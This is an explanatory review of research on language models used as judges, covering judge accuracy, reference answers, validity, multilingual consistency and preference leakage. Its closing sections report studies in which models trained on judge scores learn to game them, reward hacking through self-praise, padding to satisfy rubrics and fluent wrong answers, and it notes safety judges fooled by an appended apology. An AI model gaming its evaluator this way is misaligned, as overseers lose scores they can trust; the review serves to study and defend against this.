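JudgeBench makes judging easier in one respect, because every pair contains a wrong answer. A judge that grades answers one at a time has no guarantee that any of them is wrong, and can accept them all.

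Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that many judges come close to doing so. The team, mainly at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, rejecting any that gave incorrect advice or referred to code the student had not written.

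Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback (high sensitivity), but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (low specificity).

Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Raw agreement similarly made the judge that called every answer harmless look better than it was. The table applies this 7.5% share to three judges. The first is hypothetical, and the second has roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found to be typical.

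| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 92.5% |
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 60.5% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 68.7% | 81.5% |

Ranking the judges by accuracy puts them in the wrong order for anyone who wants to catch mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest accuracy, although it rejected more invalid feedback than any other judge. It also has the highest average of the two rates, accepting valid feedback and rejecting invalid feedback, so it was not merely stricter. But it rejected about one valid comment in six, which would matter to a school that used it as a filter.

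Low specificity also makes it harder to compare candidates. Suppose 92.5% of one model's feedback is valid and 80% of another's. The typical judge would accept 94.4% of the first model's feedback (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75) and 91.8% of the second's. The real gap of 12.5 points shrinks to 2.6, and recovering it requires human labels to estimate how often the judge accepts valid and invalid feedback.

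Jain and colleagues studied only one task and acknowledge that the result may not carry over to others. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study with a newer judge, found a similar result. It had GPT-5.4 grade answers from an assistant for students on a scale of 0 to 2. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 and human raters gave 1.24. GPT-5.4 and the human raters agreed poorly on individual answers, with a kappa of 0.14.

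Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly rejected 15% of those, some because they were correct but not specific enough, and accepted only 3% of the answers that people had rejected. Its overall agreement with people was 88.3%, lower than the accuracy of the accept-everything judge in the table, though it caught nearly all the wrong answers. Anyone who uses a judge to check correctness therefore needs to know both its sensitivity and its specificity on that task.

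### Giving the judge the right answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether giving a judge the correct answer to a question helps when it doesn't know the answer itself. They used 160 questions that financial professionals wrote from scratch, plus the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench with corrected solutions. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer correct, incorrect or unsure, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. The team excluded the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear consensus. Five of the six models then served as judges.

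Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving a judge its own wrong answer as a reference did not help. On questions that GPT-4o had failed, using its own answer as the reference reduced its kappa from 0.86 to 0.16 in pairwise comparisons.

In a separate analysis, Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference. They used questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that its answers could serve as verified references for other judges. The table shows the agreement between judges and experts, measured by kappa.

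| Reference | All questions | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Altered to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A correct reference more than doubled kappa on questions the judge could not answer. GPT-4o's verified answers gave about two thirds as much overall improvement as the experts' answers, so most of the benefit seems to come from the reference being correct, whoever wrote it. An expert may therefore save time by checking a model's solution instead of writing one. The check is necessary because judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none. Even with an expert's answer, judges were less reliable on questions they could not have answered themselves.

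A good reference answer can improve verdicts more than a stronger judge does. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, could give better verdicts with a human-written reference answer than GPT-4o gave without one.

For news summaries, a reference can even make a judge worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) scored judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing. A judge that read only the summary scored 0.565, and adding a correct reference summary left it at 0.552. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints much more precise, but adding the reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. This is probably because any summary leaves things out, so a judge may mistake a true statement for an error when the reference doesn't mention it.

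A judge cannot detect some errors without the source. In one example, a user asked how much it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but it answered that the cost could not be determined. A judge given only the answer found no error in three runs, but it detected the mistake when it was also given the passages.

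A more capable judge did not make up for a missing source text. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a collection of claims with source texts. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

### When candidates are stronger than the judge

When a new model is stronger than any available judge, a judge that relies on its own answers may penalise the model for correct answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this can completely reverse a ranking.

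Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and grades candidates against its own answers. Candidate A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and candidate B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge, so the judge marks it wrong. When the judge and a candidate are both wrong, they have given the same answer, so the judge marks it correct. The judge therefore gives A 95 points and B only 85, although B is the better model.

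This is an extreme case, because real candidates miss some questions the judge gets right, and most questions have more than two possible answers. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU as the answer key to rank ten leading models. Llama was 79% accurate, but the ranking differed greatly from the correct one.

Correcting the judge's verdicts with some true labels can remove the bias. But Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the candidate is right, using the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. They note an exception for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do.

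A defender of LLM judges can argue that, for most tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one. A reader can spot a hole in an argument without being able to write a better one, so a weaker model might be able to supervise a stronger one in the same way. Tan and colleagues tested this idea by asking four models both to solve the JudgeBench questions and to judge answers to them.

| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | Overall, solving | Overall, judging |
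|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 40.3% | 47.1% |

(The paper lists 63.3% for Llama's solving in mathematics, but seems to have swapped that figure with the one for logic puzzles: 63.3% is 62 out of 98, and only the puzzles had 98 questions.)

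All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. Overall, three of the four were about as good at judging as at solving. The comparison is approximate because a judge chooses between two answers but must choose correctly whichever is shown first, and because the coding results come from only 42 questions. Still, the results give little support to the idea that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one.

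Code is an exception because a program can easily check it by running tests, which is how JudgeBench's coding answers got their labels. The judges only read the code, so they can easily miss a bug that affects one unusual input. Whether checking is easier than solving therefore depends on the judge's tools as well as the task. A weak judge that can run tests may be able to grade a much stronger programmer.

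Answers to accounting or medical questions often can't be checked by running a test, and the wrong answers of stronger models may be harder to spot, as Sonnet's difficulty with its own answers suggests. The remaining option is a reference answer from someone who knows the subject. The finance professionals needed about an hour to write and verify each question and its answer, and GPT-4o already got 68% of those questions right. As candidate models improve, questions that still challenge them will take longer to write, and fewer people will be able to answer them.

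## Whether the score measures the intended quality

A judge's score is valid if it measures the quality its user takes it to measure. A judge can agree with human graders and give consistent verdicts without meeting this standard. Suppose a health service wants to know which of its chatbot's answers are accurate. Of 100 answers, 50 are accurate, and 25 of the accurate answers and 25 of the inaccurate ones are well written. If the human graders pass only the well-written answers, and the judge does the same on every run, they agree perfectly (kappa is 1) and the judge is fully consistent. But 25 of the 50 answers they pass are inaccurate, the same number you would expect from picking 50 answers at random.

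*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem using measurement theory, which social scientists developed for measuring abstract concepts. Random errors make a measure unreliable and can be reduced by averaging over many items, while systematic errors make it invalid and remain after averaging. The paper uses a framework with seven kinds of validity, which the table applies to judges.

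| Kind of validity | Question about a judge's scores |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Do the criteria cover every relevant part of the quality? |
| Convergent | Do the scores correlate with other measures of the same quality? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores also pick up some other quality? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict outcomes that depend on the quality? |
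| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers already know about the quality? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? |

Agreement with human graders is evidence of convergent validity. In the health service example, the scores look plausible and match those of human graders, but they lack discriminant validity because they track fluency.

### Human preference as the target

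The first premise of the argument for replacing human graders is that human preference is the right thing to measure. Zheng and colleagues defended this premise by calling preference a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness in open-ended conversation. For some purposes the premise is almost true by definition. If a company wants to know which of two greetings its users like better, a judge that predicts human votes measures the right thing, provided the voters resemble the users.

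MT-Bench's votes are harder to interpret because they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity, and largely leave out safety. If one model is more accurate and another more imaginative, the votes may be tied even though a hospital should choose the first and a novelist the second. Zheng and colleagues expected that researchers could use similar methods to evaluate honesty and harmlessness by changing the prompt. A new prompt changes the judge's criteria, but checking the new verdicts requires new human labels because the old votes record only overall preference.

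Preference may also depend heavily on how an answer looks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple classifiers to predict MT-Bench's human votes without the question, using only surface features of the two answers such as length, punctuation, hedging words and short runs of characters. The classifiers predicted 67.4% of the votes correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and two human voters agreed a little over 80% of the time.

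This result means a judge could match people on two thirds of these votes without understanding any of the answers. It doesn't prove that the voters ignored substance. Longer answers may have been better, and runs of characters can reveal which model wrote an answer. Since MT-Bench's six models differed so much in quality, a classifier that recognised GPT-4's phrasing could predict many votes correctly.

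### Four assumptions and the replies to them

Chehbouni and colleagues question four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges, including that a judge can stand in for human judgment. They object that the human labels may themselves be poor measures. In SummEval, annotators compared five summaries and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as how well written and grammatical the individual sentences were. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later studies that tested language models against these ratings. One used a scale of 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice to the definition. Another kept the definition but also tried a scale of 1 to 100, and the third gave no definition.

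A correlation that survives such different instructions is unlikely to be an accident of wording, and doubts about human labels are no reason to go back to human graders. But neither point establishes what the judge and the people have in common, which might be only a general impression of quality.

Researchers also assume that language models are capable evaluators. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges replace the definition in the prompt with their own and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge's explanation can make its verdict look sound without reflecting how the judge reached it. Judges have improved since then, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% on JudgeBench. That score is good evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the judge's score for relevance is unaffected by fluency.

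The third assumption is that LLM judges let evaluation scale. Chehbouni and colleagues worry that developers now use closely related models to write training data, supply rewards and grade the results, so a high score may reflect similarity to the judge. They also describe safety judges that rely on superficial cues. Adding an apology to a harmful text can lead such a judge to label it harmless, perhaps because refusals often contain apologies. Developers could respond by keeping the judge separate from training and checking it on private human-labelled data. Chehbouni and colleagues also accept that automation can broaden red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

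The last assumption is that judges are cost-effective. Chehbouni and colleagues agree that judges are generally cheaper than people, but they point to other drawbacks, including crowdworkers' lost income, energy use and possible bias against social groups. Bias would make the scores less valid. The other drawbacks bear on whether anyone should use a judge, not on whether its score measures accuracy, unless validity includes the consequences of using the score (consequential validity). They also have to be weighed against a benefit that Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge: judges can spare people from grading traumatic material.

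Their paper is a position paper based on a selective review, so it identifies missing evidence but doesn't supply new measurements.

### Edits that should change the verdict

Chen and colleagues measured validity directly by editing texts. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change it when an edit alters that quality. They report two rates for every judge:

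*S* = share of neutral edits after which the verdict stays the same

*R* = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

Both *S* and *R* are necessary. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Tests of consistency and bias mostly measure *S*.

The score was meant to measure whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study finds that a method may improve performance in one basin. A "scope" edit extends the claim to all basins. A "strength" edit keeps the one basin but deletes "may" or adds "substantially". A valid judge should detect that both edited versions claim too much. The neutral edits changed the formatting, made the wording more formal or reordered the clauses.

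Three people independently decided whether each edit made the sentence claim more than the evidence allowed. In an earlier version of the procedure, a language model had to confirm this, and it rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. Each time, its output identified the change but classed it as unimportant. Relying on that model would have removed the edits that judges were most likely to miss.

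The annotators could not agree whether adding words changed the claim. Some early padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add another claim. Even after the team removed such phrases, one annotator often thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded both kinds of lengthening. Tests of verbosity bias that rely on an expanded answer saying nothing new have the same problem.

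This left 246 meaningful edits and 96 neutral ones. The seven judges gave graded scores. The team converted each judge's scores into verdicts using a threshold at which its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of neutral edits.

| Judge | Same verdict after neutral edit (*S*) | Changed verdict after scope edit | Changed verdict after strength edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
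| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Average | 94.5% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the seven judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of meaningful edits. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit exaggerated a claim's scope than when it exaggerated the claim's strength. Strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge changed 21.0%.

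Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but also the least repeatable. When it graded the same text again at temperature 0, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Noise can't explain most of its sensitivity, though, because it changed its verdict after only about 8% of neutral edits, compared with 56% of meaningful ones.

The low average may understate what the judges noticed, since a judge can lower its score without crossing the threshold. The seven models were mostly small or inexpensive, so stronger judges might do much better. The experiment covered only one quality, in English. The paper's conclusion states that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but its results section lists that experiment as not yet measured.

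### Why rankings change between benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by kappa on three benchmarks, and some judges' ranks differed widely between benchmarks. The rankings should be similar if benchmarks for judges all measure one general ability.

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
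| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

The rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench, calculated from all 21 published ranks, is 0.89, but MT-Bench's correlation with either is only about 0.50.

Norman and colleagues give two reasons for the changes in rank. First, MT-Bench measures preference, while JudgeBench measures correctness. Second, JudgeBench separates judges better, with kappa ranging from 0.271 to 0.875, compared with 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench.

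Judges' scores on MT-Bench probably fall in a narrow range, because even a weak judge gets the many pairs with a clearly better answer right, and disagreement among the human voters limits how high the best judges can score. Scores can go much higher or lower on JudgeBench, because its labels are objectively correct and the style of the answers offers few clues about which one is right.

Scores on MT-Bench are so close that small differences produce large changes in rank. By a rough calculation, each MT-Bench kappa has a standard error of about 1.6 points, while judges next to each other in the ranking differ by less than a point on average, so Llama's fifth place means little. It is more informative to compare Llama with Claude Opus 4.6, which leads it by 2.4 points on MT-Bench and by 59.2 on JudgeBench.

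### Splitting the verdict into criteria

A rubric, or written list of criteria, can clarify what a score measures. HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, uses criteria written by physicians. Some apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria are used across many. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

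Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 5 for asking about other medicines, and deducts 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that does all three scores (10 + 5 − 8)/15, or 47%. One that only asks about other medicines scores 33%. The list of verdicts shows the unsafe dose, which a single overall grade might hide, but the total still ranks the dangerous answer higher. A more accurate judge would not change this ranking, because it depends on how many points someone decided to deduct for a dangerous mistake.

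According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's grader on Google's AI summaries of health information, HealthBench's data for checking graders contain 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 answers. The measure is macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", F1 combines the share of the grader's uses of that verdict that were right with the share of the physicians' uses that it reproduced:

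F1 = 2 × matches / (grader's uses of the verdict + physicians' uses of the verdict)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", so a grader that marks every criterion as met scores poorly. If physicians consider 75% of criteria met, such a grader has an F1 of 0.86 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.43.

The physicians' grades cover only the 34 consensus criteria. In the study of Google's summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria, or 85%, were written for a specific conversation. A judge's good performance on the consensus criteria is therefore only indirect evidence about most of the verdicts that make up a score.

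Graders can still disagree when the criteria are narrow. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, had two physicians grade the same 911 items. Their agreement was 0.756 by macro-F1 and 0.512 by kappa, and their total scores for a case differed by an average of 0.235, nearly a quarter of full marks. On 52 cases that overlapped with HealthBench's English data, macro-F1 was 0.667 to 0.674 between language models and physicians, compared with 0.728 between physicians.

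A rubric score still depends on how strict the grader is. On the Chinese medical benchmark in *ClinConsensus* (2026), for each of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than the benchmark's own judge did. Pombal and colleagues found that the score also depends on whether the grader is judging its own answers.

### Other languages

The sixth premise of the argument for replacing human graders assumes that results carry over to new models and tasks. Nearly all the evidence so far is in English. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found 650 papers on LLM judges in a large archive of language research, but only 33 that used them in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data.

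Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same questions and answers in up to 18 languages per task and 25 in total. The answers were the datasets' reference answers, so a perfect judge would accept them all in every language. They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Their abstract reports an average of about 0.3, but the published values average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

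Low kappas are hard to interpret here because nearly all the verdicts are the same, which leaves little room for agreement to exceed chance. The last column below shows how often a judge's verdicts in two languages matched, calculated from the acceptance rate and kappa.

| Judge and task | Reference answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Matching verdicts in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
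| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o's kappa for summaries was the highest in the study, yet its verdicts matched less often than GPT-3.5's did on question answering. It also rejected a third of the reference summaries, although some of those may have been poor. The test contained no wrong answers, so it could not detect the opposite error of accepting one.

Inconsistent verdicts across languages are still a concern. Verdicts in Spanish and German were closer to those in English than verdicts in languages with less training data. For mathematics in Telugu, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts agreed with its English ones at a kappa of 0.002, about what chance would produce. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was a model trained specifically for many languages. Asking for an explanation with each score made GPT-4o more consistent in the two tasks where Fu and Liu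 tested it.

Consistency across languages doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge was more consistent on a set of exam questions than on a test of story endings (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 versus 0.24), but less accurate (56% versus 74%).

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) created wrong answers by using a program to damage good ones. The program shortened an answer, shuffled its sentences, changed numbers, removed names or repeated sentences. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, then chose between the original and the damaged answer, with each pair presented in both orders.

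| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy and consistency and subtracts penalties for position and verbosity bias. KC describes Swahili as 23 points behind Hindi, but the difference is 16.4 points, or 23% of Hindi's score. The results come from one small judge and only ten original answers per language, so they give a reason to test judges in Swahili but can't show how well judges in general would do.

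The edits may do more damage in some languages than in others. One of them removes capitalised or name-like words, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so this edit may have changed less text in those languages. If so, part of the difference between languages comes from the test itself.

### Agents' action records

Judges increasingly grade agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines or databases to carry out tasks. The judge receives a record of the agent's actions as well as its final answer. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and the agent looks up another city, the reply may still read well, so a valid judge has to detect the wrong city in the record.

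KC defines nine ways to damage such a record, including changing the details passed to a tool, swapping tools, inventing a tool call, leaving out a step and repeating steps to make the record longer. KC warns that a judge that does well on ordinary text may prefer the smoother record even when the agent gave a tool the wrong details. This is plausible, given how many small but important changes the judges in Chen and colleagues' experiment missed. *BabelJudge* provides a way to test the warning but no evidence for it yet, because KC reports no results for agents.

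## What happens when models are optimised for a judge's approval

The experiments so far mostly tested judges on answers that nobody had chosen for their scores. That changes when a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, or generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods reward answers that score highly, whether because they are good or because the judge made a mistake. This is the hardest test of the sixth premise of the argument for replacing human graders, that results carry over to new models.

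### Why the best score is often too high

A judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus the judge's error. In this invented example, the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with quality.

| Answer | Quality | Judge's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The scores are a reasonable guide overall, correlating with quality at 0.65. But a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer gets C, which is only average in quality for the group. C scored highest because the judge overrated it by three points.

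*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general rule. For independent quality and error that both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of *n* answers beats the average answer by:

gain in score = σ × κ*ₙ*

gain in quality = *r* × σ × κ*ₙ*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, *r* is the share of their variance that reflects quality, and κₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, *r* is ½, so half of the apparent gain from picking the top-scoring answer is error. The top-scoring of four answers has an expected score 1.46 points above average, but its expected quality is only 0.73 points above average. For the top-scoring of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77.

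Picking the answer a judge scores highest can do harm when the judge makes rare but very large errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores 10, and no other answer scores above 9. A test on 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer, so the judge may look reliable. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer to each question gets a worthless one on 0.4% of questions when there are four answers to choose from, and on 63% when there are 1,000.

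Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, each time making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so a rare kind can become common. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the judge's error into bias and noise. A model can learn to exploit the bias by producing whatever the judge consistently overrates, but it can't learn to exploit the noise, which is random. The paper calls it reward hacking when training increases the bias in the scores without improving the answers.

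### Learning to write like the judge

A model can benefit from a judge's preferences even if the judge's scores aren't used in its training. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7B model on 3,000 conversations with GPT-4's replies, which more than doubled its MT-Bench score but hardly raised its MMLU score. Alpaca-7B, trained on a similar amount of different text, scored higher on MMLU (40.1 against 37.3) but lower on MT-Bench (4.54 against 5.95). GPT-4 was also the judge, so the model's MT-Bench score may have risen because it learned to answer better, or only because it learned to write like GPT-4.

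Keeping the trained model fixed and changing the judge can separate these explanations. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Preference Leakage*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teacher models. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged these student models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

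For each student, the team compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average from both teachers in the pair:

excess = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the mean excess for the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. Since 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, the score is 20%.

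| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The students' quality cannot explain the high scores, because both judges evaluated the same answers. The scores near zero may mean that GPT-4o and Llama did not favour their students, or that the two models' preferences are so similar that they cancel out.

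Unlike family preference, this bias can extend to models from other developers through their training data. It was weaker when the judge was a related model rather than the teacher itself. The score for the Mistral students fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with other judges from the same series as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and to 2.8% with older related models. It was only 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' choices between two answers instead of copying the teachers' answers.

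The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, though a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges can therefore favour a familiar style without recognising its source.

### Choosing among four answers

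A judge's errors matter more when its scores are used to pick the best of several answers, because they then affect which answer the user gets. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but choosing the top-scored answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing.

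Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. GPT-5 often correctly scored all the answers to one prompt below all the answers to another, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But that set included 500 easy pairs, and the advantage was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

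### Training on a judge's scores

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded its answers against rubrics, and the scores were the reward. To track quality separately, the team had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to answers from successive stages of training.

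GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, while the three stronger judges' scores levelled off. At each stage, the team calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that all three stronger judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

A better training judge reduced the problem considerably. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of training. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the stronger judges on about 92% of criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini in medicine and 76% in science.

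A second problem, in the rubrics, remained. When the three stronger judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the model could gain more by adding material than by avoiding mistakes. HealthBench's rubrics have a similar imbalance, so the rising score on that benchmark is weaker evidence of improvement.

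Wang and colleagues tested the role of bias more directly by training Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions with a judge they had biased to give extra credit for self-praise. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without that bias raised it to 47.4. In two of eight combinations of bias and dataset, however, the model never learned to exploit the bias, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

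High agreement with a gold judge before training does not prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. The largest of these reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the gold judge. Yet when models were trained against the smaller judges that scored without reasoning, most eventually received the maximum score from them while the gold judge's ratings fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Liu and colleagues also showed that answers of no value to the user can score well on benchmarks that use an LLM judge, even when that judge was not used in training.

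Mathematics avoids this difficulty because the correct answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on elementary word problems. The judges saw each problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smallest model on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps.

| Training judge | Answers the judge accepted | Correct answers |
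|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

All five judges accepted more answers from models trained on their scores, but accuracy never rose and usually fell. Many of the wrong answers were fluent and nearly right. The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted one solution by a larger model in which every step was correct except the last sum, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The judges and these models were all small, so we can't use the figures to predict how much less reliable a leading judge would become.

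### Which defences have evidence behind them

A stronger judge helped in both medicine and mathematics, but it can be expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, only for periodic checks. On medical questions, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%.

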